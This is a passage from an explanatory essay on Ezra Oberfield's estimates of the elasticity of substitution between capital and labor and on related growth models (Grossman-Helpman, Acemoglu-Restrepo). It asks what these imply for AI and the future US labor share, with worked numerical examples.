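# What Ezra Oberfield's growth models imply for AI and future labor income

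## How easily capital replaces labor, and what Oberfield measured

The labor share is the fraction of income in an economy or sector that goes to workers as pay and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital, or to the owners of firms as profit. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor included a constant labor share in his list of stylized facts about growth, and the US share was roughly constant for decades. It has fallen since about 2000, and many people expect AI to push it down further.

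Ezra Oberfield is an economist who has measured how readily firms replace workers with capital when workers become more expensive, which is central to that expectation. He does not appear to have written about AI. His publication list on EconPapers, *Details about Ezra Oberfield*, has no title on the subject, though the author entry dates from April 2025. He came closest in a literature review, *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022), which asked whether the share will keep falling. Any conclusion about AI drawn from his work is therefore an inference from measurements and models he made for other reasons.

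### The labor share today

Workers received 52.8 percent of the output of US nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960 and a usual range of 54 to 57 percent since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The labor share probably did not recover in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, so the labor share fell again unless output prices fell at least as fast.

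Labor's share of income varies with the measure used. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter by the Commerce Department's measure, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Labor's share is hard to measure partly because self-employed people's income combines pay for work with a return on their business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. Grossman and Oberfield cite a 2013 estimate that this assumption, combined with a drop in self-employed hours, accounted for about a third of the apparent decline in labor's share up to then.

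The measured labor share also depends on how depreciation is treated. Both official figures use income before subtracting the value capital loses to wear and obsolescence. Software and computers lose value quickly, so as firms use more of them, a growing part of gross income goes to replacing old equipment and makes no one richer. Several studies in the 2022 review found that the net labor share, after depreciation, was still within its historical range. Even so, Grossman and Oberfield accepted that on any measure the US share was well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s.

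### Why an elasticity of one is the dividing line

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when wages rise one percent relative to the cost of capital. Capital's income is the cost of capital times the amount of capital, and labor's income is the wage times the amount of labor. When relative wages rise one percent, this directly lowers the ratio of capital's income to labor's income by one percent, but firms also use more capital per worker, which raises the ratio by σ percent, so the net change is σ − 1 percent.

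Suppose a sector pays workers 60 dollars of every 100 it spends on labor and capital, and wages then rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital. With an elasticity of 0.6, firms use about 6 percent more capital per worker, which is too little to offset the higher pay, so the labor share rises to 60.9 percent. With an elasticity of 2, they use 21 percent more capital per worker, and the labor share falls to 57.7 percent. With an elasticity of exactly one, the labor share stays at 60 percent because the increase in capital per worker offsets the higher pay.

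Economists call capital and labor complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, firms replace some workers with machines even if the two are complements, but not enough to reduce labor's share of costs. Cheaper capital also raises wages relative to the cost of capital, so by itself it raises the labor share if the elasticity is below one and lowers it if the elasticity is above one.

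Firms' demand for labor relative to capital depends on production methods as well as relative prices. A new method can lead firms to want fewer workers per machine even if wages and capital costs don't change. Economists usually call such a shift the bias of technical change. Oberfield uses the term for any shift in the demand for labor relative to capital at given prices, whether or not a technology caused it.

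### Measuring the elasticity from individual plants

National statistics record wages, capital costs and the amounts of capital and labor for many decades, but Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that such data cannot separate the elasticity from the bias of new technology. Suppose wages rose by 20 percent relative to the cost of capital, and capital per worker also rose by about 20 percent. An elasticity of one with no bias would produce that record, but so would an elasticity of 0.5 together with new technology that by itself raised capital per worker by 10 percent. To estimate the elasticity anyway, many economists have assumed that the bias is zero or that it grows at a constant rate, and their estimates differ widely.

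In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Oberfield and Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, instead started with individual factories and built up to the whole manufacturing sector. Their main source was the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years.

The plant-level step, which Raval first published in 2019, relies on differences in wages between commuting zones, groups of counties within which people travel to work. Raval assumed that plants everywhere pay about the same for capital, because it moves easily around the country. He compared plants in the same industry and measured how the ratio of capital costs to labor costs varied with the local wage, after adjusting that wage for workers' education, experience and demographics. The slope of this relationship equals σ − 1. Local wage gaps last a long time (the correlation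 between 1990 and 2000 is 0.93), so the comparison shows how plants adjust to a permanent difference in wages.

There is an obvious objection. Wages in an area may be high because its workers are more productive in ways that the data miss. An hour of work there costs more but also yields more, so plants have little reason to change their mix of capital and labor, and the estimate drifts toward one. To deal with this, Oberfield and Raval used three sets of instruments, which are variables that shift local wages for reasons that should have nothing to do with the technology of local factories:

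- **National growth of other industries.** When an industry outside manufacturing expands nationwide, workers in areas where it is already a large employer gain better alternatives, and factories there have to pay more.
- **Industry pay premiums.** Some industries pay more than others for similar workers. Local wages rise when an area's mix of jobs tilts toward those industries, or when the industries already there raise their premiums nationwide.
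- **Climate and geography.** People accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Sunshine, humidity, temperature and the slope of the land therefore predict wages.

The climate instruments also avoid a weakness of the other two. Local services may buy from a factory or supply it, so a boom in them could affect the factory directly as well as through wages. The weather has no such link to the business cycle. All three sets of instruments gave similar estimates, between about 0.3 and 0.6, and using them together gave values from 0.41 in 1997 to 0.54 in 2007. Estimates without instruments were close to these. Comparing only plants within the same firm gave higher estimates, roughly 0.55 to 0.65, possibly because large firms even out pay across their sites. Oberfield and Raval summarize the plant-level elasticity as roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

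### From one plant to the whole sector

An economy's elasticity of substitution can differ from that of its plants. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that plants with fixed ratios of machines to workers can add up to an economy with an elasticity of one. When wages rise, a plant that relies heavily on workers has to raise its prices more than a highly mechanized competitor does. Some customers switch to the competitor, so capital per worker in the sector rises even if no plant changes its methods.

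In the simplest version of their model, Oberfield and Raval derive a formula that adds up the two channels:

aggregate elasticity = (1 − χ)σ + χε

Here σ is the plant-level elasticity and ε measures how strongly customers respond to price differences between plants. The weight χ measures how much plants differ in capital's share of their costs. It is the variance of those shares, weighted by plant size, divided by the highest variance possible for the same average. If every plant uses the same mix, χ is zero and a wage increase doesn't shift sales between plants. If some plants use only capital and the rest only labor, χ is one and all the substitution happens between plants. χ depends on the variance because a plant's distance from the average determines both how much business it gains or loses when wages rise and how much that gain or loss changes the sector's overall mix.

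Real factories also buy materials, often at similar prices, so a local difference in labor needs has a smaller effect on the final price. The full model therefore replaces ε with a scale elasticity, which combines how strongly customers respond to prices with how easily plants can swap materials for capital and labor. Customers respond strongly, with demand elasticities between 3 and 7 across industries in 1987, but materials make up about half of costs, and the scale elasticity averaged 2.9.

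With χ at 0.1, its average across industries, and a plant-level elasticity of 0.45, the calculation is:

0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.405 + 0.29 ≈ 0.70

So the movement of sales between plants raises the elasticity from 0.45 to about 0.70, which is still well below one. With the same two elasticities, χ would have to reach about 0.22 before capital and labor stopped being complements, and no industry in the 1987 data had a value above 0.2. Oberfield and Raval calculate that even 0.2 would require the spread in plants' ratios of capital to labor costs to be more than three times as wide as the one they observed. This is the strongest part of their case, because they measure the spread directly from plants' accounts, without relying on the instruments.

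Oberfield and Raval estimate that the elasticity for manufacturing as a whole is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has declined slightly over time. When they hold the plant-level and demand elasticities at their 1997 values and let only the sector's composition change, the aggregate elasticity falls from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. When they re-estimate everything in each census year, it falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007, and about half of this larger decline comes from customers becoming less responsive to price. The 2014 working-paper version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, reported a stable value of about 0.7 since 1970, so the decline is less settled than the level.

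They also allowed for plants opening and closing. In that case, their main estimate is an upper bound on the elasticity, and an estimate that follows the same plants over time is a lower bound. On average, the range is 0.35 to 0.65. Allowing for directed technical change, in which higher wages steer invention toward saving labor, raises the long-run elasticity closer to one but not above it.

### What lowered the labor share in manufacturing

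The labor share in US manufacturing fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011, while the share in the whole economy fell from 70 to 62 percent. Oberfield and Raval used their estimated elasticity to calculate how much the actual change in wages relative to capital costs would have moved the labor share on its own, and attributed the rest of the decline to the bias of technical change.

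Wages rose relative to capital costs throughout the period from 1970 to 2010. Because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one, this raised the labor share by 0.10 percentage points a year up to 1999 and 0.08 points a year in the following decade, or roughly 4 points in all. The bias of technical change lowered the labor share by about 20 points over the same period, and half of that decline came after 2000.

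If the elasticity were 2, rising relative wages would themselves have lowered the labor share, because firms would have bought machines in large numbers. The bias would then account for only 7 points, none of them before 2000. The raw data are the same in both cases, so determining whether technology or cheap capital reduced workers' share requires knowing the elasticity first.

The timing of the decline is another reason to doubt explanations that work only through cheaper or more plentiful capital. The labor share fell much faster after 2000 than before, but the yearly contribution of relative prices hardly changed over four decades. Slower wage growth explains only about a fifth of the decline. If wages had kept growing at their pace of the 1950s and 1960s, the manufacturing labor share in 2010 would have been 59 percent rather than 55.

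### The rival estimate of 1.25

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2014. They compared countries and found that the labor share tended to fall more where the price of investment goods, such as machinery and computers, fell faster. Cheaper capital lowers the labor share only if the elasticity is above one, and their preferred estimate was 1.25. At that elasticity, the roughly 25 percent worldwide fall in the relative price of investment goods explains about half of the decline in the global labor share. Thomas Piketty, whose account of rising inequality relies on capital accumulation, arrived at an elasticity of 1.3 to 1.6.

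Grossman and Oberfield give several reasons for caution. Many countries import most of their machinery, so opening up to trade makes capital cheaper while also changing the demand for workers in other ways. The comparison may therefore mistake the effects of trade for the effects of cheaper machinery. Investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though less steeply, and the labor share was stable then. I think work by Andrew Glover and Jacob Short is the most damaging.

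They made two separate adjustments, one to the selection of data and one for changes in real interest rates. Either adjustment eliminated the correlation between investment prices and labor shares, and without that correlation the evidence no longer implies an elasticity above one.

Grossman and Oberfield also point out that 1.25 is out of line with most other studies. They cite Oberfield's own estimate, so he is a party to the dispute, but they also cite a broad survey by Robert Chirinko and a 2015 study by Berthold Herrendorf and colleagues, who found an elasticity of 0.84 for the US economy as a whole. Part of the gap may also come from which countries were studied. Oberfield and Raval found in 2014 that the elasticity is substantially higher in less-developed countries, and a worldwide comparison includes many of them.

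Joachim Hubmer offered separate support for the higher figure in 2020. Labor shares fell more in American industries that rely more on equipment than on buildings, and equipment is the kind of capital that became cheaper. Grossman and Oberfield reply that his conclusion depends on how he groups the inputs. He assumes that equipment and buildings combine into a single kind of capital, which then combines with labor. If equipment combines first with labor and then with buildings, the same evidence fits with capital and labor being complements overall.

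### Limits of the estimate

The range of 0.5 to 0.7 is for American factories, but current AI systems work mostly in offices. Oberfield and Raval warn that their figure is not directly comparable with estimates for the whole private sector. Herrendorf's estimate of 0.84 suggests that the elasticity for the wider economy is also below one, but closer to it. The plant data end in 2007, long before firms could buy software that writes programs or answers customers.

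The estimate also describes only how the mix of capital and labor responds to modest price changes, starting from the plants and methods that existed at the time. It may not hold if the cost of some kinds of machine work falls by nine-tenths. Using local wage gaps to predict the effect of a national change in wages requires a further assumption, since plants can choose where to locate and new technology spreads across the country. Oberfield and Raval found little response to wages in neighboring areas, which is reassuring, but they concede that it is hard to say anything definitive.

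The 20 points of bias need the most care in any argument about AI because they are a residual, which Oberfield and Raval say includes changes in markups, trade barriers, consumer tastes and demographics as well as technology. A firm that gains market power and raises its prices adds to the bias without installing any machines, and so does one that moves its most labor-intensive work abroad. Oberfield and Raval note that the fairly steady bias they find is consistent with a slow spread of automation, the central process in models where machines take over workers' tasks. But their method cannot be used to determine how many of the 20 points come from automation.

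## If AI makes capital more productive: the case for a stable labor share

The most hopeful reading of Oberfield's work for AI starts from his finding that capital and labor are complements. Suppose AI only makes each machine do the work of more machines, which economists call capital-augmenting technical change. Software that lets a data center handle twice as many requests would count, but a program that takes over work only people could do before would not. When capital and labor are complements, capital-augmenting change raises the labor share. The growth models that Oberfield wrote with Gene Grossman, Elhanan Helpman and Thomas Sampson give a reason why the share might stay roughly stable instead of rising without end.

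### Better machines when the return on capital is fixed

Let r be the yearly cost of using one unit of capital, and A the amount of work that unit does. Growth models often treat r as fixed in the long run, because savers keep adding capital until its return falls back to the level they require. Oberfield and Raval assume that each plant's elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same whatever its mix of capital and labor. If the whole economy also works this way, and firms earn no monopoly profits, then

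capital's share of income = (r/A)^(1 − σ)

with A in suitable units. The ratio r/A is the price of a given amount of machine work, so doubling A has the same effect as halving the cost of capital. With σ below one, capital's share falls.

Take an elasticity of 0.6 and a starting labor share of 60 percent. Doubling A multiplies capital's share by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, so it falls from 40 to 30 percent and the labor share rises to 70 percent. Firms get about 90 percent more machine work but spend 5 percent less on it. With the number of workers fixed, larger improvements have these effects:

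| Machine productivity | Labor share | Wages, relative to the start | Output, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 70% | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| Rises 10-fold | 84% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Rises 100-fold | 94% | 3.0 | 1.95 |
| Rises without limit | approaches 100% | at most 3.6 | at most 2.15 |

Wages and output have a ceiling because production still needs labor. If firms could not replace workers with machines at all, free machine work would not raise output, since the number of workers would still limit it. Workers would collect the 40 percent of income that used to go to capital, so wages would rise by two-thirds. With an elasticity of 0.6, firms can replace some labor with nearly free machine work, so each worker supports more output, but at most 2.15 times as much as before.

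When capital becomes more productive, the labor share rises for any elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below one, but the limit on wage growth depends heavily on the exact value. At Herrendorf's estimate of 0.84 for the whole US economy, doubling capital productivity (A) raises the labor share only to 64 percent. If A kept growing, wages could eventually rise at most 24-fold. At an elasticity of 0.5, wages could rise at most 2.8-fold.

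Oberfield has not published this calculation, and it extrapolates from an estimate that covers only modest price changes. He and Raval also avoid assuming a particular production function for manufacturing as a whole.

The calculation also conflicts with the historical record. Capital has been getting cheaper for decades, which has the same effect on r/A as machines getting better. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) reports that between 1947 and 2013 the price of US investment goods fell by 2.0 percent a year relative to consumer goods, and the price of equipment by 3.8 percent. At 2 percent a year, capital became almost three-quarters cheaper over the period. With an elasticity of 0.6, that should have raised the labor share from 60 to about 76 percent. Instead, the share was roughly constant until about 2000 and then fell, so something must have offset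 the effect of cheaper machines.

### Uzawa's theorem

Balanced growth is a long-run path on which output, consumption and capital grow at constant rates and income shares don't change. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that a standard growth model can have such a path only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one or there is no capital-augmenting progress.

Suppose, for example, that output grows by 3 percent a year and capital receives 40 percent of income. On a balanced path, the capital stock also grows by 3 percent a year. If each machine also becomes 2 percent more productive every year, the total work machines do grows by 5 percent. Output growth is the average of growth in machine work and labor's work, weighted by their income shares, so labor's work must grow by about 1.7 percent (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.7 ≈ 3). Machine work therefore grows 3.3 points faster than labor's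 work each year. Unless the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, this gap changes the income shares, so the path is not balanced.

Economists usually model education by counting an educated worker as equivalent to several uneducated ones. Grossman and colleagues prove that education modeled this way does not make labor's work grow as fast as machine work. Suppose schooling raised the growth of labor's work in the example to 5 percent. Output would then grow faster, investment would grow with it, and machine work would grow by 8.3 percent, so the gap would still be 3.3 points.

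### How schooling could keep the shares stable

The four economists found a way out by assuming capital-skill complementarity, which here means that more capital raises the value of an extra year of schooling by a larger percentage than it raises the value of an untrained worker. In the version they published later, output is

Y = F(e^(−ah) · A · K, e^(bh) · B · L)

where K is capital, L is the number of workers, h is their level of skill, and A and B are the productivity of machines and workers. The positive numbers a and b determine how skill affects production. The minus sign seems to imply that skilled workers make machines less productive, but skill also raises the labor term, and the overall effect of more skill is to make an extra machine more valuable. At given wages and capital costs, firms with more skilled workers want more capital per worker.

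Better machines lower capital's share because the elasticity of substitution is below one. But they also raise the return to education, so people study longer, and their added skills raise the demand for capital, which pushes its share back up. In this production function, the two effects cancel exactly if h rises each year by the growth rate of machine productivity divided by a. Grossman and colleagues show that people who want to maximize their income would choose enough schooling for h to rise at that rate.

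In one version of the model, people can become production workers straight away or first spend time training as managers. Better equipment raises managers' pay relative to workers' pay, so more people train as managers until lifetime earnings in the two careers are equal again. The growing proportion of managers keeps capital's share of income constant.

Schooling also removes the ceiling on wages. With a fixed level of skill, even unlimited improvement in machines could raise wages only 3.6-fold in the example above. In the model with schooling, wages grow at a steady rate as long as machines keep improving steadily, because workers keep getting better at using them.

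Some of the evidence fits, since average years of schooling rose for more than a century among Americans born from 1876 onward. But the four economists prove that essentially only one form of the production function produces the exact balance. They argue that every model of balanced growth needs some such restriction. Their theory explains how the labor share could have stayed constant while capital became cheaper, but it does not establish that schooling was the reason.

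*Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason to doubt Karabarbounis and Neiman's (2014) elasticity of 1.25. Countries where machinery became cheaper also tended to become better educated. If education raises capital's share, ignoring it means attributing part of its effect to cheaper machinery and overestimating the elasticity.

### Why faster growth could raise the labor share

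In the 2017 model, each generation lives only for an instant, so nobody weighs time spent studying now against higher pay years later. As a result, the long-run labor share does not depend on how fast technology improves. *The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017), a second paper by the same four economists, gives people longer lives, and they developed the theory further in 2021. In the second paper and the 2021 one, faster progress raises the long-run labor share, whether it improves machines or workers.

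The effect works through interest rates. When people expect to be much richer in the future, they want to spend some of that income now, so they save less and interest rates rise. How much rates rise depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily households postpone spending in return for interest. If this elasticity is 0.5, one extra percentage point of income growth raises the interest rate by two percentage points. Most estimates put the elasticity below one, in which case interest rates rise by more than wage growth does.

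A student gives up pay now for higher pay later. Faster wage growth makes schooling more attractive, but higher interest rates discourage it, and here the interest rate has the larger effect. People therefore acquire less skill than they otherwise would at any given level of technology. Because skill raises the demand for capital, the lower skill level reduces capital's share of income and raises labor's, provided the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one. If machines improve faster, years of schooling still grow faster, but they lag further behind the technology.

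The economists developed the theory to explain the opposite case, a slowdown. US productivity growth has been about one percentage point a year lower since the 1970s than in the decades before. They set the model's parameters to match the postwar US economy and found that a slowdown of this size could explain between half and all of the observed fall in the labor share. Their VoxEU column, which the think tank Equitable Growth republished in 2018 as *The productivity slowdown and labor's income share*, gives estimates from their preferred version of the model. The labor share falls by 4.6 percentage points if workers' productivity grows more slowly and by 5.9 points if machines improve more slowly, compared with an actual fall of five or six points.

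If the model works about as well in reverse, an AI boom that added one point to annual growth would eventually raise the labor share by around five points. The size of the effect is uncertain because the strength of capital-skill complementarity was the only parameter the economists could not set from standard data. They either made assumptions about the direction of technical change or estimated the parameter from differences between US states and industries. The smallest fall in the labor share across all their versions was 1.5 points. In 2021 Grossman and colleagues called better estimates of this complementarity the most pressing need for empirical work.

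They also cite a 2020 study by Charpe, Bridji and McAdam, who found long cycles in the labor share in the United States, Britain and France since the late 1800s. The share tended to be higher when incomes grew faster. This supports the prediction, though many other things changed over those cycles. The recent American record fits less well, since productivity grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026 while employees' share of income fell. But a single quarter is too short to test a long-run theory, and the prediction applies only once schooling has adjusted.

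### Where AI could break the mechanism

The prediction depends on interest rates rising, and they may not rise everywhere. In the 2021 model, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share in the long run is

(b + γL − r − ν) / (a − γK)

where γL and γK are the growth rates of labor-augmenting and capital-augmenting technology, r is now the interest rate, and ν is the yearly risk of death. If r stays fixed, faster progress of either kind raises capital's share. It lowers capital's share only because r rises too. An industry or region that borrows in a national market cannot move the interest rate much by itself, so Grossman and colleagues expect fast-growing industries and regions to have higher capital shares. A falling labor share in the industries that adopt AI first would therefore be consistent with their theory. By the same logic, a country that gained from AI while the rest of the world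 did not could see its labor share fall if it borrowed at world interest rates.

AI may also weaken the link between capital and skill. In 2021 the four economists noted that in many models of automation, skilled workers operate the robots that replace less-skilled workers. But AI systems can write software and draft legal documents, work that usually takes people years of study to learn. If more schooling no longer makes people better at working with the newest machines, better machines give them no reason to stay in school, and the theory no longer predicts that faster growth raises the labor share.

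Losing this link would not by itself hurt workers as a group. As long as capital and labor remained complements, better machines would raise the labor share, as they did in the simple calculation. The share would fall if machines also became substitutes for labor in general. But if AI replaced many educated workers, that would be a reason to doubt both the link and the complementarity between capital and labor, so it would be risky to give up the first and still rely on the second.

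Even if the newest machines reward skill, people can learn only so fast. In the 2021 model, people who have left school keep studying part-time, and they spend a fraction γK/a of their time on it, where γK is the rate at which machines improve. If a is 0.2, workers spend a tenth of their time learning when machines improve by 2 percent a year, half of it at 10 percent, and all of it at 20 percent, which leaves no time to work. The balanced path exists only if γK is below a. AI progress could therefore be too fast for education to offset, but nobody can say how fast that is without a good estimate of a.

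The model also assumes that the risk of death is the same at every age, so each generation can stay in school longer than the last without running out of working life. Grossman and colleagues concede that realistic lifespans would probably rule out exact balanced growth. Years of schooling began rising more slowly for Americans born after about 1950.

### Directed technical change

Inventors may also help stabilize the labor share. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argued in 2002 and 2003 that companies try hardest to save on whichever input is taking a growing share of their costs. In his theory, savers can supply more capital whenever it is profitable, but the supply of workers is limited. As wages rise, labor takes a growing share of costs, and companies look for inventions that get more from each worker. When capital and labor are complements, these inventions bring labor's share back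 down. In the model's long run, all progress is labor-augmenting, so balanced growth is possible under Uzawa's theorem.

Grossman and colleagues see a difficulty with this theory. If companies eventually stopped improving capital, its quality-adjusted price should have stopped falling, but it has fallen for decades. When they added directed invention to their own model with schooling, companies generally kept improving both machines and workers.

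Directed invention is also why Oberfield and Raval put the long-run elasticity between their own estimate and one. They measured the short-run elasticity, because they compared plants at a single point in time, when all of them had access to the same national technology. Over time, new inventions dampen the initial change in income shares but do not reverse it. As a rough illustration, if the long-run elasticity were 0.8 instead of 0.6, doubling the productivity of machines would raise the labor share from 60 to 65 percent rather than 70. Directed invention would also dampen a fall in labor's share, since companies would have more reason to save on capital if it made up more of their costs.

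### Grossman and Oberfield's outlook

In their 2022 review, Grossman and Oberfield used these ideas to assess whether the labor share will keep falling. They wrote that many economists expect automation, robots, globalization, market concentration and an aging population to push it down further, and that some fear it could reach zero, but Grossman and Oberfield called themselves "more sanguine".

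Grossman and Oberfield expect the economy to reverse shocks to income shares, such as a sudden burst of automation, at least partially in the longer run. Their main reason is that the labor share was remarkably stable for more than a century, even though the shares in individual industries often changed greatly and many forces could have moved the total. They think something must have been returning the share to its usual level, and they suggest directed technical change and schooling as candidates. Another possibility is that parents have more children when they expect them to earn well, which would increase the supply of workers.

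They argue only that the labor share is likely to stay within a fairly narrow range, not that it will return to a particular level, and they call the conditions for an exactly constant share "delicate." They also admit that economists have not firmly established what the stabilizing forces are, which are hard to measure because they work slowly and may not show up in comparisons between firms or regions.

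The argument from history has weakened since the review appeared in April 2022. The official US labor share had then been roughly steady for a decade and had recently risen a little, but it has since fallen to a record low. Grossman and Oberfield gave no timetable for a recovery, so the new low does not prove them wrong, but their prediction is also hard to test. Even if they are right, AI could reduce workers' share of income for decades before that share recovered, because schooling responds mainly as new generations enter the workforce.

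## If AI takes over workers' tasks: the Acemoglu–Restrepo view

The case for a stable labor share assumes that AI makes machines better at work they already do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo instead model machines taking over tasks that only workers could do before. In their models, this automation lowers the labor share even when capital and labor are complements.

In *Modeling Automation* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Oberfield and Raval's 2014 paper to support an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 0.5 to 1, and they agree that capital-augmenting progress then raises the labor share. But such progress can never lower wages in a standard model, and their own research suggests that robots have lowered wages in parts of the United States. They therefore conclude that economists should model automation differently.

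### The task model

In the task model, firms produce output by combining many tasks. Some tasks require a worker. Either a worker or a machine can do the others, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Tasks are usually complements, so having plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A clinic whose software reads scans almost for free still needs someone to treat the patients. The elasticity between tasks, s, measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another.

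In a simple version, machines do a fraction I of all tasks and are equally good at each of them. If A is again the productivity of machines and r/A the price of machine work, then

capital's share of income = I(r/A)^(1 − s)

When s is below one, more productive machines reduce capital's share, as in the earlier calculation. But capital's share also rises in proportion to I, whatever the value of s.

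AI can change both A and I. When a company first uses software to answer customers' calls, I rises, and the pay of the people who used to answer them becomes income for the owners of software and computers. When a later version of the software answers the same calls with half the computing power, A rises. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this second change the deepening of automation, and it is equivalent to capital-augmenting technical change.

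Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the elasticity between capital and labor in their model equals s as long as technology alone determines which tasks machines can do. Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore a natural starting point for s. That range may be somewhat too high, because factories in high-wage areas may also have automated more tasks, which would appear in the plant data as substitution between capital and labor.

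### How far automation lowers the labor share

Suppose the elasticity is 0.6, machines do half of all tasks, and capital receives 40 percent of income. AI then lets machines do 62.5 percent of tasks, a quarter more than before. If the price of machine work doesn't change, capital's share of income also rises by a quarter, to 50 percent, and labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent.

Wages nevertheless rise by about 30 percent. At the start, a machine does a task for only 36 percent of what a worker costs, so automating an eighth of all tasks saves a lot of money. Because the return on capital is fixed in the long run, the savings go to workers as higher wages. Output per worker rises by 56 percent, which is more than wages rise, so workers' share of output falls.

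Machines would have to become about 1.75 times as productive to bring the labor share back to 60 percent. A must rise by about 1/(1 − s) percent, which is 2.5 percent here, for each 1 percent increase in I to keep the shares stable. At Herrendorf's elasticity of 0.84 for the whole US economy, machines would have to become four times as productive to offset the same amount of automation. When the elasticity is below one, better machines raise the labor share, but the share still falls if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Oberfield and Raval would count such a fall as part of the bias of technical change.

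### When automation lowers wages

The wage gain in the example depends on firms almost doubling the capital stock. If AI took over the same tasks before anyone could build more machines, the existing machines would have to cover more work. Their owners could charge more for them, and displaced workers would compete for the remaining tasks.

| | Labor share | Wages, relative to the start | Output per worker, relative to the start |
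|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do 50% of tasks | 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Machines do 62.5%, with no new capital | 39% | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| Machines do 62.5%, after capital has adjusted | 50% | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| The same, with machines 1.75 times as productive | 60% | 2.05 | 2.05 |

Without new capital, wages fall by 30 percent. As firms add capital, both wages and the labor share recover, because capital and labor are complements. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this reasoning to dispute Piketty's claim that capital accumulation caused labor's share to fall. In their model, firms accumulate capital in response to automation, which reduces workers' losses.

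Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the immediate effect on wages into two parts. The displacement effect lowers wages because workers are left with fewer tasks. The productivity effect raises wages because cheaper production increases output and therefore demand for the tasks workers still do. The displacement effect can easily be stronger. In one of their examples, with an elasticity between tasks of 0.7, automation lowers wages whenever the capital stock is between 2 and 6.5 times annual output, a range that includes the US ratio of about 3.

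The productivity effect is small when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces, so Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt. A phone system that saves a company 2 percent on each call displaces as many operators as one that saves 80 percent, but it frees up far less money to spend on other work. A major AI breakthrough could be better for wages than a mediocre one that automates the same tasks.

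### New tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the long stability of the labor share by the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. If automation only took tasks away from workers, the labor share should have been falling since the Industrial Revolution. In the model, each new task replaces an old one that machines were doing, so I falls. If new tasks in the example brought I back from 62.5 to 50 percent, the labor share would return to 60 percent without any improvement in machines.

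*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) shows that automation and the creation of new tasks can keep pace with each other. Automation makes labor cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to invent tasks for people. This keeps the economy on a stable balanced growth path, unless capital is so cheap relative to wages in the long run that firms automate everything. This response to cheaper labor is another candidate for the stabilizing force that Grossman and Oberfield think has held the labor share within a narrow range.

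Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that the creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987 but was about half as fast as automation from 1987 to 2017. AI could also make new tasks less helpful to workers. A new task helps workers only while they can do it more cheaply than a machine, and a general-purpose AI system might learn it as soon as people do.

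### Grossman and Oberfield's objections

Grossman and Oberfield object to the way economists use the word "automation." Some use it to mean that firms use more machines, and others to mean that firms adopt new technologies. Firms choose how many machines to use, so having more machines cannot be the original cause of a falling labor share. Something else, such as lower prices or a new invention, must have made firms want them. The task model avoids this confusion in theory, because its parameter I describes which tasks machines can do. The confusion is harder to avoid in empirical studies, which usually have data only on which machines firms bought.

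Their more serious objection is that comparisons between firms or industries leave out any change in wages that affects the whole economy. Suppose new software lets every worker in one industry do 10 percent more work, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.65. At unchanged wages, the ratio of labor's income to capital's income in that industry falls by about 3.5 percent. If the same improvement reaches every industry, wages eventually rise by 10 percent, and the ratio goes back up by 3.5 percent. An economist comparing industries would find that the most innovative ones had the largest declines in labor's share, even though innovation had left the national share unchanged.

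They apply this criticism to *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018), a prominent study by David Autor of MIT and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University. Autor and Salomons measured automation in an industry as the productivity growth common to that industry across many rich countries. Using data for 19 countries from 1970 to 2007, they estimated that this growth lowered the labor share by about 10 percent, or 7 percentage points. About half of the decline came directly from the industries that became more productive, and the rest came from effects on their suppliers and customers and from shifts in spending and output between industries.

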